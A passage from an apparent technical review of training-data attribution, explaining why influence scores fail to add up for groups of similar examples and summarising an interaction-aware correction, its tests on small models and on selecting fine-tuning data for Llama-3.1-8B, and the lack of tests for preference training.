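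The pairwise prediction test may explain this. It fits a separate weight for each query, using some of the second method's own rankings, and the weight can be negative. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as perfectly predictable. So would two methods that agreed on half of the queries and reversed the order on the rest, although their average correlation would be zero. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that one method may be a useful substitute for another despite a low correlation, but that is safe only if we know whether its ranking is reversed. Agreement between two methods also doesn't show that either is right, and the study involved no retraining on changed data.

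### Why scores don't add up for groups

The LDS predicts the effect of a group by adding its members' scores. This can fail even if each score is correct. Suppose the validation loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, the model is at $\theta=1$, and adding either of two near-identical examples would lower $\theta$ by 0.5. The first-order formula predicts that each example lowers the loss by 0.5, so the two together should lower it by 1, but the loss starts at only 0.5. Adding the first example actually lowers it by 0.375, and adding the second lowers it by another 0.125.

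Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct this by including the curvature of the measurement, $H_f=\nabla^2f(\hat\theta)$. Let $\delta_i=\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ be the estimated parameter shift from removing example $i$. The effect of removing a group $S$ is then

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal I_f(z_i)+\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\delta_i^{\top}H_f\,\delta_j.$$

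The first sum is the usual estimate, and the second has a term for every pair of examples. When the measurement is a loss, a pair's term is usually positive if the two examples move the model in similar directions, so it reduces the predicted benefit of removing many similar harmful examples. Adding examples instead of removing them changes the sign of the first sum only. In the example above, the second sum is $\tfrac12(-0.5-0.5)^2=0.5$, which corrects the predicted change from −1 to −0.5.

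This corrects only one source of error, because the parameter shift for a group is still estimated by adding the shifts for its individual examples. If we remove both 4 and 9 from the three numbers in the opening example, the mean falls from 5 to 2, but the summed influence scores predict a fall to 4. The measurement is linear in $\theta$, so $H_f$ is zero and so is the new term. The error comes from the training loss, which loses two-thirds of its curvature when we remove the two numbers.

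Heo, Yun and colleagues tested the formula on six small combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to an image network. They chose groups of similar examples, for which adding scores works badly, and retrained from scratch without each group. The formula had the highest rank correlation with the actual effects in all six cases, up to 0.67 above summed scores. An earlier correction by Basu and colleagues, which adjusts the parameter shifts instead, was unstable.

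They then used the formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. They picked 13,534 examples from the pool used for LESS, one at a time, so that each example had to add something to those already chosen. The table includes two of the seven tasks and shows averages over five seeds.

| Selection method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra questions (AQuA) | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
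| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Summed influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| Text embeddings (NV-Embed) | 58.0 | 8.4 | 61.8 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores did worse than choosing at random. Using the same gradients and curvature but accounting for overlap between examples did better than random. But the experiment didn't include a simpler way of adding variety, such as taking the nearest example for each target in turn, which worked well for Nayak and colleagues, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires this particular formula. The language-model experiment also tested data selection, so the evidence that the formula predicts the effect of removing a group comes only from the small models.

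### Which tests cover preference training

None of the tests in this section fine-tunes a model on preference pairs. Li and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues, Quirke and colleagues, and Schoenegger and Roth all study next-token training, as does *Under the Influence*. In principle, the interaction formula would also apply to preference pairs, though Heo, Yun and colleagues didn't test this. For example, two pairs in which people chose the longer reply could have similar margin gradients, and their combined effect would then be smaller than the sum of their scores.

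In one of the preference experiments described earlier, Moya and colleagues checked predicted effects against refitting, but only for policies with 20 features. The OLMo 2 experiment compared rankings, not the sizes of predicted effects, and the LDS results for reinforcement learning come from simulated robots. None of these experiments measured an LDS for a language model trained on preferences.
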